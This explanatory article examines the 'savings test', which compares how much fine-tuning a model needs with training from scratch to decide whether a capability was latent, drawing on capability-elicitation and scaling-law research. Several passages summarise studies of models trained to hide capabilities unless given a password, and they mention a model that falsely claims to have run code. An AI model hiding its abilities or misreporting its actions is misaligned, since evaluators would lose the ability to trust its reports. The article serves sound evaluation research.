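# Fine-tuning savings over training from scratch as a test of latent capability

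## What problem is the savings test meant to solve?

The savings test is a proposed way to find out whether a trained neural network already had a capability that it failed to show. Testers take a network that fails at a task and train it a little further until it succeeds. They then compare the amount of extra training with the amount a fresh model, one without the first network's earlier training, needs to reach the same score. If the first network needed far less, they conclude that the capability was latent, meaning that the network already had it and the extra training only brought it out. Much of the interest in the test comes from people who check AI systems for dangerous skills before release. The test rests on an older philosophical question about what it means to say that something can do what it is not doing.

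### Weights, training and loss

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its architecture determines which operations the function performs and in what order. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers used in those operations, and there are often billions of them. Before training, the weights are random, so the model outputs gibberish.

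Training changes the weights so that the model gives correct answers a higher probability. The usual measure of error is the loss. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition, −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y for an input x. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half means a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one eighth means a loss of 3 bits. A training algorithm takes a few examples at a time, calculates small changes to the weights that would lower the loss on them, and applies those changes before taking the next few. Because a large model can memorise its training examples, researchers judge it by its held-out loss, which is the average loss on examples from the same source that were kept out of training. Training compute is the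 number of arithmetic operations used in training, and it grows with the number of weights and the amount of text.

Pre-training is the first, large training run on broad data. Fine-tuning is further training of the pre-trained model on data or rewards for a particular task, while training from scratch starts from random weights. *Code Llama* (2023) compares the two directly. Researchers at Meta took Llama 2, which had already processed two trillion tokens of text, and trained it on 500 billion more, mostly computer code. They also trained an identical model of 7 billion parameters from scratch on the same mixture. By the end, the model trained from scratch had reached the loss that the fine-tuned model had reached 240 billion tokens earlier, about halfway through its training. The fine-tuned model therefore needed roughly half as many tokens to reach that loss, which is a modest head start.

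The running example will be a smaller case from the LessWrong post *Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation via fine-tuning*, in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had to sort tweets into positive and negative. The model failed when given a deliberately unhelpful prompt to evaluate the text and output only its evaluation, with no mention of sentiment. After fine-tuning on 256 labelled tweets, it sorted unseen tweets well, and it could also do so with everything translated into French. This worked even when the labels were "horizontal" for positive and "vertical" for negative, a code the model could only have learned from the fine-tuning.

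GPT-4o-mini readily judges sentiment when prompted to, so no test is needed to show that it could do this before fine-tuning. The author chose the task for that reason. A test is needed when a model fails under every prompt anyone has tried, because those failures don't establish whether it lacks the ability.

### Why evaluators fine-tune

When a prompt fails to elicit a capability, the problem may only be that the prompt was bad. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour before training can look the same whether a capability is latent or absent. An evaluator who uses only prompting therefore risks reporting that a dangerous capability is absent when it is latent.

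In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, so they knew which capabilities were hidden. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often fully restored a hidden capability without the password. It could also restore other capabilities, including some locked behind different passwords. Fine-tuning seemed less reliable when good demonstrations were lacking, which may happen when a model's hidden skill exceeds that of the people writing them.

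In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) later built models whose hidden capabilities were harder to recover. Prompting still revealed them on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a code-writing task.

An evaluator's goal for the test depends on the threat. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates two purposes: bounding what a human adversary could get out of a model by modifying it or building tools around it, and bounding what inputs met in deployment might unlock. For the adversary, whether a capability is latent matters because it can affect how much data and compute fine-tuning takes. A thief who fine-tunes stolen weights can gain a dangerous capability either way, but a latent one may need little data and compute, so people with few resources could reach it. Donoway and colleagues argue that a capability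 someone must teach the model sits behind a higher and more predictable barrier.

### The trivialization objection

Fine-tuning guards against missing a capability at the risk of finding capabilities everywhere. The objection goes like this:

1. A sufficiently large network, given enough examples and compute, can learn almost any task that examples can specify.
2. So for almost any network and any task X, it is true that the network could do X after fine-tuning.
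3. That includes a network with random weights, because training from scratch is simply further training that begins there.
4. A network with random weights cannot do X in any sense worth having.
5. So "could do X after fine-tuning" cannot be what having the capability to do X means.

The first premise is the most open to challenge. Some theorems show that a large enough network, with suitable weights, can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but they don't show whether training will find those weights. Real networks also have a fixed size, so some of them will be unable to do some tasks.

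The objection survives this because it needs only a much weaker assumption. GPT-4o-mini began as a network with random weights and gained its capabilities through training, so with enough training, a random network of the same architecture could do anything the model can do now. For every capability that an evaluator is likely to ask about in a working model, then, some random network "could do it after training".

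Experiments on hidden behaviours, which a model can produce but shows only in unusual contexts, illustrate the objection. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour while letting only a random fraction of the trainable weights change. One of their models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has a known tendency to claim that it ran code when it did not. With 5% of the trainable weights free to change, it reached 0.64 of the score that unrestricted fine-tuning gave for this behaviour. The figure was 0.00 for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs, which a large search had not found in the model. When too many weights could change, the model learnt these behaviours as well, and the gap closed. The result does not carry over directly to capabilities, because these behaviours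 are tendencies, but it does show how unlimited training can erase the difference that an evaluator is looking for.

An obvious fix is to limit the amount of fine-tuning data. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its Codex models, is an early example. It treats a model as capable of a task if fine-tuning "on a much smaller quantity of data than used in pre-training" gets the model to perform it. The same passage also allows any other technique that harnesses latent capabilities instead of adding new ones, which assumes the distinction in dispute. The limit is also loose. One per cent of Llama 2's two trillion pre-training tokens is 20 billion, and an untrained model could learn many narrow tasks from that.

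The kind of training doesn't show whether a capability was already latent, either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while training on rewards may only amplify what was already available if it keeps the model close to its starting point.

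### What it means for a model to be able to do something

Another response is to leave fine-tuning out of the definition. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X were it to "try".

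Harding and Sharadin do not assume that a model has intentions. On their account, a model can do X when, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X if being directed at X is the best explanation of that output. They offer a behavioural check for whether the output is directed at X. The output should change when the tester alters something relevant to X, and stay the same when the alteration is irrelevant. Suppose a tester asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is adding, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything also gets the original sum right, but its answer does not change when 23 becomes 24, so its success is no evidence that it can add.

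This gives the intuitive answer for the tweets. Under the vague prompt, GPT-4o-mini was presumably doing something other than judging sentiment, so those failures don't count. Under a clear prompt it "tries" and succeeds, which shows without any retraining that it had the capability all along.

A random network never tries to do anything, so "if it tried, it would succeed" could be true of it by default. Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, a model that training has made wholly unable to attempt hate speech. They suggest adding a condition from the literature on human abilities, that the model must have some action practically available to it by which it would typically succeed. They also warn against ascribing a capability from a narrow range of attempts. Together, the condition and the warning seem enough to avoid counting a random network as capable.

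Harding and Sharadin's account depends on identifying a language model by its architecture and parameters alone. The prompt and the procedure for sampling an answer are background conditions, which the tester may vary freely to find a setting where the model succeeds. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so on their view it produces a second model, whose success is not, strictly speaking, a success of the model under test. They think tuning an existing model differs only in degree from training a new one that starts from the old one's weights.

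This answers the trivialization objection. What a random network could become is not evidence of what it can do, because training would turn it into a different model. But the answer requires a very strict notion of sameness, on which changing a single weight produces a new model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and its fully fine-tuned version. Testing a model altered so slightly should still give an evaluator some evidence about the original, and Harding and Sharadin leave room for this. They call the choice of boundaries between models largely conventional, and they allow in a footnote that if very little compute, relative for instance to the original training, is enough to make a model succeed, this is indirect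 evidence that it had the ability before.

Password-locked models show how such evidence can work. They perform the task when the prompt contains the password, and a little fine-tuning reveals the capability to a tester who does not know the password. The harder case is a model that would perform the task after fine-tuning on ten examples but not in response to any prompt. By the conditional analysis, this model lacks the capability. Many evaluators would still call the capability latent, and that description seems more useful to someone worried about stolen weights.

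### Savings as a reply

The savings test compares how much fine-tuning a pre-trained model needs with how much training a fresh model needs to reach the same score on held-out examples. If the pre-trained model needs only a small fraction of the fresh model's training, the capability counts as latent.

Almost any network could learn the task, so the savings test measures how much less training it takes to fine-tune the network than to train one from scratch. A random network shows no savings, since it has no advantage over another random network. Psychologists have long reasoned similarly about people who relearn forgotten material quickly.

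The savings test compares fine-tuning with training a fresh model on the same task, which gives some idea of how much learning the task itself requires. Harding and Sharadin suggest the original training compute as the yardstick, but that compute covers everything the model learnt in pre-training, most of it irrelevant to the task. Fine-tuning on an easy task will look small by comparison even if the model has to learn the task from nothing.

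That leaves two choices open, the fresh model and its budget. The fresh model might have random weights and the same size as the tested model, or it might be smaller, or it might have its own pre-training with the task-relevant material removed. The budget is how much data and compute it may use before the testers declare that it has failed. If the budget is too small, the pre-trained model wins easily, and if it is very large, the test may be too expensive to run. The tweet example specifies neither the fresh model nor the budget. *Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation via fine-tuning* calls 256 tweets wildly insufficient for training a model from random weights, which is very likely right, but the post includes no fresh model and so gives no figure for how many tweets one would need.

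## How is the test stated exactly?

To compare two amounts of training, testers have to measure each. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, has long had a suitable measure called time to threshold. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) defines it as min{t | h(t) ≥ τ}, the smallest number of training steps t after which the learner's average score h(t) is at least τ, a score the researchers pick beforehand. The savings test uses a measure of training with the same form.

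### The cost of reaching a score

The testers choose a task, a target score s on held-out examples, and a training method, which includes the data, algorithm and settings. C(θ, s) is the least training by that method that a network with starting weights θ needs to score at least s. If the network has not reached s when the training budget runs out, the testers know only that C(θ, s) is greater than the budget.

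The measured savings can depend on the unit used to count training. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, lists processor time, clock time, episodes and actions as possible units for time to threshold. For language models, the obvious candidates are training examples and compute. Someone who trains three times on the same 256 tweets uses 256 examples but as much compute as one pass over 768. A thief with stolen weights will care about examples if they have only a few good demonstrations, and about compute if they have plenty of data but few chips.

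Scores also fluctuate during training, so a model may first reach s by luck. The same problem affects machine unlearning, where researchers try to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. They sometimes measure "relearn time", the number of epochs (passes through the data) the model needs to regain its old accuracy on the removed data. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), waiting for the exact old accuracy can mislead, so a refinement called the Anamnesis Index allows a margin of α per cent around it. In a savings test, researchers can reduce the effect of fluctuations by averaging over several runs and setting s slightly below the best expected score.

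The interval between score checks also limits the savings the test can measure. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* evaluates its learners before training and then after every 1% of it. If two runs of equal length use this interval, the smallest nonzero amount of training the test can record is 1% of a run and the largest is 100%. The measured savings then cannot exceed a factor of 100, even if the true savings are larger.

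### The savings ratio

The savings ratio divides the fresh model's cost by the pre-trained model's cost:

R(s) = C(θ_fresh, s) / C(θ_pre-trained, s)

An R of 100 means the fresh model needs a hundred times as much training as the pre-trained model to reach s. An R of 1 means pre-training made no difference to the amount of training needed, and an R below 1 means it increased that amount.

An early experiment with video games found values of R both above and below 1. In *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a program without any transfer from another game took 435 epochs to reach a score of 400. Programs that drew on another game, in four different set-ups, took 357, 319, 746 and 872 epochs, which gives an R of about 1.2, 1.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Transfer did not raise the starting score in any of the four, so a tester who looked only at performance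 before training would have missed that transfer sped up learning in two set-ups and slowed it in the other two.

R differs from the "transfer ratio", which the survey *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines as final performance with transfer divided by final performance without it. For OpenAI's Codex models, the transfer ratio would be about 1 and R would be above 1. Starting from the language model GPT-3 gave no better results than training from scratch, possibly because the fine-tuning dataset was so large, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that the models fine-tuned from GPT converged faster.

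The formula does not count the training done during pre-training. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* calls this the weak transfer setting and contrasts it with the strong setting, which counts all training. The weak setting is the right one for the savings test because the test is about what the weights contain now. The strong setting should be used to decide whether pre-training is worth the money.

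With these definitions, the test counts a capability as latent in a model if two conditions hold:

- Before any fine-tuning, the model scores below s.
- R(s) is greater than k, a threshold that the testers state in advance.

### Why a random network scores 1

Suppose the model under test is a network with random weights. The fresh model is then another random network of the same design, trained by the same method. The amounts of training the two networks need are draws from the same distribution, so on average they are equal and R is 1. With any threshold above 1, the random network does not count as having a latent capability, so the savings test avoids the trivialization objection.

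In this test, "on average" should mean that R is the average number of training steps for one group of networks divided by the average for the other. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) trained small networks five times each from different random weights, and in some settings the final accuracy varied a lot between runs. The number of steps needed can vary in the same way. Suppose both groups contain random networks that each need either 100 or 300 steps, with equal probability. Comparing single pairs of networks gives ratios of 1/3, 1, 1 and 3 equally often. Those ratios average 1.33, which wrongly suggests a saving, while dividing one group's average by the other's gives exactly 1.

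However, a random network has more capability than the objection assumed. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) took transformers (the usual architecture of language models) with random weights and trained only the embedding layers, which turn input tokens into lists of numbers and turn the network's final numbers back into tokens. The resulting models reached 100% accuracy on four tasks, including adding ten-digit numbers and checking whether parentheses balance. Zhong and Andreas conclude that transformers have some algorithmic capabilities before any training, and that a suitable encoding is enough to reveal them.

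One can doubt that reading, since much of the performance depends on the learned encoding. When only the output layer was trained, accuracy on unseen sums in modular arithmetic (addition that wraps round at a fixed number, here 199) was 0.4%. But the savings test gives the same result whichever reading is correct. If random transformers can add in some sense, so can the fresh model, and R is still 1. The test can therefore detect only what pre-training has added, not abilities that come with the architecture.

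### The argument from savings to capability

R is a ratio of costs, and getting from there to a claim about what a model can do takes an argument:

1. The fresh model's cost measures what the task demands of a learner that starts with nothing relevant to it.
2. When conditions are matched, a lower cost for the pre-trained model is due to its starting weights.
3. What those weights supply is the capability itself, and not just its prerequisites.
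4. So when R(s) is large, the pre-trained model already had the capability.

The test assumes that the amount of training the fresh model needs is a measure of the task. This premise fails if the fresh model is slow for reasons that have little to do with the task. The training settings might suit fine-tuning but work very badly for a random network. The fresh model might also get stuck because the task's examples are a bad place to start learning, much as a child given only calculus problems would take a very long time to learn arithmetic. In both cases, the poor teaching method inflates R. The results on random transformers raise a smaller problem, because the fresh model starts with an architecture that suits addition. This reduces the training it needs and so makes the test stricter.

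Even when the premise holds, "what the task demands" can include much more than the skill being tested. A fresh model learning to sort tweets by sentiment must also learn English from the tweets. The amount of training it needs is an accurate measure of the whole task for a model starting from scratch, but very little of that training may concern sentiment.

**Starting weights as the cause.** If two runs differ only in their starting weights, then a reliable difference in how much training they need must come from those weights. An experimenter can come close to meeting this condition by using the same architecture, data and scoring, and enough repeated runs to rule out luck. Settings are harder to match. The learning rate, which controls how large each change to the weights is, may have a different best value for a random network than for a trained one, so giving both the same value can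 handicap one of them. It seems better to put the same effort into tuning both and let each use the best value found. If the pre-trained model gets a week of tuning and the fresh model gets the default settings, the runs differ in more than their starting weights.

The argument is weakest at distinguishing a capability from its prerequisites. The weights might hold the full skill, or they might hold things that make it quick to learn, such as vocabulary or a general readiness to learn new tasks. Either would reduce the fine-tuning needed. The weights might also hold the answers to the test questions. OpenAI wrote the 164 problems in its Codex benchmark by hand because the public code its models had trained on already contained solutions to problems from many sources.

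Unlearning researchers make nearly the same inference when they treat a short relearn time as a sign that the model has kept the information. *UNO* (2025) tests this inference against a control. It takes image generators that have supposedly forgotten a class of pictures, trains them on that class for 50 updates, and compares how much of the class returns with how much appears in a model retrained without those pictures. Unlike a random network, this control already has most of the prerequisites for learning the class, because it has learned everything else. On CelebA, a face dataset, more of the class returned in every unlearned model than appeared in the control, which suggests that information had survived. On MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset, less returned than appeared in the control.

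### Four cases

The definition is easier to judge with examples, and the costs in these are invented unless a source is named.

The first example is English-French translation. A model pre-trained on web text in both languages fails to translate when tested, perhaps because it continues the English text instead. Fine-tuning on 500 sentence pairs brings it to s, while a fresh model needs 5 million pairs. R is therefore 10,000, and the capability counts as latent by any sensible threshold. That conclusion is surely right if the web text included many translated documents. If it included none, the model would have learned English and French separately, without seeing how one maps to the other. R would probably still be very large, because the fresh model has to learn both languages and the pre-trained model has to learn only the connection between them. The test would therefore give the same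 result whether the pre-trained model had already learned to translate or had learned only the two languages.

The problem is clearer with a random 20-digit number that the model has never seen. There are 10²⁰ such numbers, so the digits carry about 66 bits of information, none of which could have come from pre-training. Pre-training can still produce savings if the task is only to reproduce the number after training on it, though a strict tester might reject this case because a single arbitrary number leaves nothing to hold out.

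In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained models on random strings, which could not have been in any earlier training data, and found that pre-trained models memorised them faster than untrained ones. Pythia-1B, a pre-trained model with a billion parameters, needed 29 epochs to memorise a string of 1,024 random letters with 99% accuracy, but only 8 after it had memorised 15 other strings. If a tester treated the original Pythia-1B as the fresh model and the copy trained on those 15 strings as the model under test, R would be about 3.6, even though neither model contained the new string. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports the same effect with random binary sequences, where training on some of them reduces the number of presentations needed for any new one.

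It is less clear how much of this comes from ordinary pre-training. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, found that the best models could recall random strings well after only three exposures. He then repeated the experiments with a model that had the same design as GPT-J, one of the largest he tested, but was trained on only 143 million tokens, or 0.04% of what GPT-J had processed. It did about as well, and slightly better in some tests with random material. So if pre-training helps models memorise nonsense, most of that help seems to come very early. But because this model had still been trained, the experiment can't show how a random network would have done.

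These savings are a clear counterexample to the third premise, since the weights made learning faster without containing what the model learned. A high threshold reduces such false positives. For example, the practised copy of Pythia-1B would pass with k at 2 but fail with k at 10.

A toy sum causes the opposite error. Suppose the task is to add two single digits and write the result in an unusual format. A fresh model reaches s after 2,000 examples, and any model needs at least 500 to pick up the format. A pre-trained model that adds perfectly and lacks only the format then has an R of 4. In general, if f is the cost of learning the format alone, no model's cost can be lower than f, so

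R(s) ≤ C(θ_fresh, s) / f

With k at 10, no model can pass on this task, however well it adds. Some addition tasks are easy for a transformer to learn. Zhong and Andreas trained one that represents each token with only 16 numbers, and it still scored 97.2% on addition modulo 199. A low R on a task that is easy to learn from scratch is therefore no evidence that the skill is missing. Testers can check for this problem in advance by estimating the right-hand side of the inequality, and if it is below k, they should choose a harder version of the task.

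The first condition of the test excludes a model that already succeeds without fine-tuning, because a capability the model already shows is not latent. Such a model needs no fine-tuning, so R is undefined. But whether a model already succeeds depends on the prompt. GPT-4o-mini qualifies for the test under the vague tweet prompt but not under a clear one, so testers should apply the first condition to the best prompt they can find.

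Models just short of the target cause a related problem. If a model scores 79% and s is 80%, a single training step may be enough to reach s, and R will be very large even though the model has gained almost nothing. Reporting R for several values of s remedies this.

### The Codex criterion

The appendix on alignment in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* has a much simpler rule. A model is capable of a task X if it has "the (possibly latent) capacity to perform task X". Either of two conditions is sufficient. The first is that the model can be made to perform X by prompting, by modifying its internals, or by fine-tuning on far less data than pre-training used. The second is that the model is capable of some task Y that it could not solve without doing X. According to a footnote, the definition, which covers misalignment as well as capability, has "various problems and subtleties".

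OpenAI wrote the definition so that it could call a model misaligned if it gives a worse answer than the user wants while being capable of the better one and of recognising which one the user wants. Codex wrote buggier code when the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it contained clean examples, and the appendix treats the clean result as proof of what the model was capable of. A generous sufficient condition is enough for that purpose. Inferring that a model can do X from its success at Y is hard in other cases, because testers who can't see inside the model rarely know whether it needs X to solve Y or has found another way.

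The fine-tuning condition and the savings test can give different results on an easy, entirely new task. Suppose 199 newly invented symbols are randomly assigned the numbers from 0 to 198, and the task is to add them modulo 199. There are 199² = 39,601 possible sums, and at three tokens each the complete table comes to under 120,000 tokens. A model pre-trained on two trillion tokens would be fine-tuned on at least 16 million times less data, so by the Codex condition it was capable of the task all along. But a transformer trained from scratch can also learn modular addition from part of such a table. If the pre-trained model needs just as many examples, R is 1 and the savings test finds no latent capability.

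The savings test gives the better result here, since nobody had assigned the symbols when the model was trained. Disagreements should mostly be in this direction, because a fresh model could in principle repeat the pre-training first, so R can't greatly exceed the ratio of the amount of pre-training to the amount of fine-tuning.

### Practical reach

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, by Yuhao Li and Shengchao Liu, instead asks whether a behaviour was already within the model's practical reach. It calls the set of such behaviours the model's accessible support. A behaviour belongs to this set if the model can produce it within finite budgets for sampling, decoding, search, optimization and divergence. Divergence is how far training may move the model's output probabilities from the original ones. Further training is elicitation if it makes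 behaviours in the set more frequent, and creation if it brings new behaviours within reach.

The budgets are meant to block another version of the trivialization objection. A language model gives nearly every string of tokens a probability above zero, so with unlimited sampling it would eventually produce almost anything. Within the budgets, Li and Liu distinguish "basins", where the model produces the behaviour in ordinary use, from "tails", where the behaviour appears only after many samples. Behaviours behind "barriers" require a long run of unlikely steps. In the extreme case beyond barriers, the model gives the behaviour no probability at all.

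Their mathematics explains why a large jump in performance may still be elicitation. Suppose that training maximises a reward r and also penalises divergence from the original model, with strength β. The best new distribution multiplies the old probability p₀(y | x) of each response y by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For two responses a and b to the same prompt, this gives

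log [q(a)/q(b)] = log [p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

where q is the new probability. If the original model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 0.1% of the time, the right answer overtakes once its advantage in reward exceeds β × ln 900, or about 6.8β. Just below that point the wrong answer still leads, and well above it the right one dominates, although the model could produce both from the start.

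The savings test can disagree with Li and Liu's criterion. Suppose that a task has answers 40 tokens long and that the model gives each correct token a probability of one half. It will produce a complete correct answer about once in 2⁴⁰, or a trillion, attempts, so a budget of 10,000 samples, with no changes to the weights, is far too small to elicit the behaviour. Now suppose that fine-tuning on 200 examples raises the probability of each correct token to 0.99. The model then gets 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, of its answers right. If s is 60% and a fresh model needs 2 million examples to reach it, R is 10,000, and the capability counts as latent under the savings test but not under Li and Liu's criterion with this budget.

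Changing the budget can remove the disagreement. If a checker could confirm each token as it came, the model would need only two tries per token on average, or 80 in all. An optimization budget that allowed 200 examples of fine-tuning would also bring the behaviour within reach. Li and Liu accept this dependence, saying that the regions are relative to the model, the decoding method, the evaluation signal and the compute budget, and that accessible support has no unique estimator. The savings test also requires choosing s, k and the fresh model, but its comparison with a fresh learner gives some indication of whether 200 examples is a little or a lot for the task. Li and Liu's criterion suits an evaluator worried about what users can draw out of a deployed model by sampling, while the savings test suits one worried about stolen weights.

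In practice the two criteria may often agree. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model to match medical terms with their identifier codes. The model already contained some of the pairings but did not produce them reliably when it always chose its most probable output. This latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of fast learning. The model had finished learning those terms by epoch 10 but was still learning others through epoch 20. The study compared facts within one pre-trained model and did not train a model from scratch, so it bears only on the denominator of R.

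## What do scaling laws for transfer say about the size of the savings?

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs to predict a model's loss from its size, data or compute. Most scaling laws are power laws, in which multiplying the data by ten, for example, always multiplies the predicted quantity by the same factor. A scaling law for transfer also accounts for pre-training, so testers can use it to estimate R before running the test. That estimate could help them choose a threshold. The law would also show whether R depends heavily on things other than what the model already knew.

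### Reading the savings off two curves

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much earlier training on English helps a model learn the programming language Python. They trained transformers in three ways:

- on Python from scratch
- on English text and then on Python
- on an equal mix of English text and code in other programming languages, and then on Python

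The model sizes and the amounts of Python data each spanned four orders of magnitude, and the full dataset had 22 billion characters. Every model trained until its held-out loss on Python stopped improving.

These losses can be converted to savings by comparing two curves of loss against the amount of Python, both for models of the same size. One curve is for training from scratch, and the other is for fine-tuning after pre-training on text. For a given amount of fine-tuning data, D_F, the total effective data, D_E, is the amount of Python that a model trained from scratch needs to reach the same loss as the pre-trained model. The difference, D_T = D_E − D_F, is the effective data transferred, which is the extra Python that a model of the same size would need to make up for its lack of pre-training.

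R follows directly. Let the target s be the loss that the pre-trained model reaches with D_F characters, and let testers count training in characters of Python. Then

R(s) = D_E / D_F = 1 + D_T / D_F

When D_T is much larger than D_F, the 1 is negligible and R is about D_T / D_F. Hernandez and colleagues give the example of a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, which is a few thousand lines of code. On their curves, D_T is about 1,000 times D_F.

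This R counts each character of data once, however many passes training makes over it. For small datasets, fine-tuning took two to five times fewer passes than training from scratch on the same data. But a model trained from scratch needs a far larger dataset to match the fine-tuned one, and larger datasets usually take fewer passes, so R in compute could be well below R in characters.

### The power law and its coefficients

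A simple formula fitted the results in what Hernandez and colleagues call the low-data regime:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

N is the number of parameters, excluding token and position embeddings. The low-data regime covers datasets of at most 10% of D(N), the amount of Python that brings a model of size N within 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python.

For models pre-trained on text, k is 1.9 × 10⁴ and α is 0.18. For models pre-trained on text and other code, k is 2.1 × 10⁵ and α is 0.096. Because β is 0.38 in both cases, Hernandez and colleagues suggest that it depends only on the architecture and the target data. They treat α as a measure of how close the pre-training data is to the target, with a smaller α meaning closer.

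The exponent β is positive because pre-trained models can make use of extra size when data is scarce. With a fixed, small amount of Python, models trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew, while pre-trained models kept getting better. The savings from the same pre-training data therefore grow with model size.

For the 40-million-parameter model, N = 4 × 10⁷, so N^0.38 is about 774. With D_F = 3 × 10⁵, D_F^0.18 is about 9.68. Multiplying these by the formula's coefficient of 1.9 × 10⁴ gives a D_T of 1.4 × 10⁸ characters, which is 475 times D_F. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

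| Pre-training data | Parameters | Python for fine-tuning (characters) | D_T (characters) | D_T / D_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 40 million | 300,000 | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 475 |
| Text | 40 million | 3 million | 2.2 × 10⁸ | 72 |
| Text | 400 million | 300,000 | 3.4 × 10⁸ | 1,140 |
| Text and other code | 40 million | 300,000 | 5.5 × 10⁸ | 1,820 |
| Text and other code | 40 million | 3 million | 6.8 × 10⁸ | 227 |

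The formula gives 475, while the curves gave about 1,000. A factor of two is small for a fit that covers more than four orders of magnitude in model size and three in data, but it could still change the result of a test. If the threshold were 500, the model would pass using the curves but fail using the formula.

### The same model on both sides of a threshold

The amount of fine-tuning data matters much more. Suppose testers set a threshold of 100 for R. The text model passes when fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, with an R of about 476, but fails when fine-tuned on 3 million, with an R of about 73. R drops below 100 at roughly 2 million characters. Both tests use the same weights and are meant to show whether the model had a latent ability to predict Python.

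Both cases seem to lie within the low-data regime, so the formula should apply. For models of only a million parameters, Hernandez and colleagues place the high-data regime above about 100 million characters. The threshold is presumably higher for a model 40 times larger, and 3 million characters is only 3% of 100 million.

The verdict changes because more fine-tuning data lowers the loss that a model trained from scratch has to match. That model needs about 143 million characters to match the model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, and about 218 million to match the one fine-tuned on 3 million. The data needed from scratch therefore rises by only half while the fine-tuning data rises tenfold. Pre-training gives the model a large head start, but each further improvement takes more fine-tuning data.

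In the other direction, R has no obvious upper limit. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolate their formula to a model the size of GPT-3 fine-tuned on a single character of Python, and estimate that it would do as well as a model trained from scratch on 370 million characters. Taken literally, this makes R about 370 million. They call the estimate relatively speculative because it extends the formula by two orders of magnitude in model size and five in data. R is so large here because the model is just short of the target before fine-tuning, so an R of 500, for example, means little unless the target is also given.

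Model size also affects whether a model passes the test. Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies D_T by about 2.4, so a large model will easily meet a threshold that a small model with the same pre-training data narrowly misses, if each is compared with a fresh model of its own size. Whether the large model should pass so easily depends on which fresh model is the right comparison.

### Was the transfer really from English?

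Web text contains some Python, for instance in tutorials. If the "English" models had already trained on Python, D_T would measure the effect of that earlier training, and the savings would be little evidence of transfer from one kind of text to another.

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether Python hidden in the pre-training text explained their results. Before any fine-tuning, their larger text models predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text dataset. If hidden Python explained all of that, the text must have been about 0.3% Python, and adding another 0.3% should have doubled the effective data. When they added that much, the effective data increased by a factor of 4.5. They conclude that most of what they had measured was transfer from English.

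The result rules out the simplest explanation, in which each hidden character of Python is worth one character of training from scratch. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that Python mixed into English might be worth several times its own length because the English helps the model use it. If effective data grows in proportion to the Python in the mix, a 4.5-fold rise from an extra 0.3% implies an original share of 0.3 / 3.5, or about 0.09%. Web text could contain that much stray Python. A direct count would have helped, but "Scaling Laws for Transfer" added a known amount of Python instead of measuring how much was already there.

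### When pre-training makes learning harder

With enough Python, the smallest models did better when trained from scratch than when pre-trained first. Small pre-trained models failed to match models trained from scratch even with 10 or 100 times D(N) characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because pre-training seems to leave the weights less able to adapt to a large new dataset.

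In a savings test, ossification would push R below 1. If only the fresh model can reach the target loss, no amount of fine-tuning will get the pre-trained model there, and R is effectively zero. That would be weak evidence that the pre-trained model lacks the capability, because it may predict Python very well and miss only the last small improvement.

It is not clear how general ossification is. Hernandez and colleagues note that better tuning might have removed it and that large models might behave differently. Measurements are also less reliable with so much data, because the curves nearly overlap and so a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in effective data.

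*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) later found a related effect in larger models, including OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. The paper finds that long pre-training makes the weights more sensitive to changes, so fine-tuning does more damage. This is nearly the opposite of ossification, in which the weights are supposed to change too little. Both effects mean that more pre-training does not guarantee larger savings.

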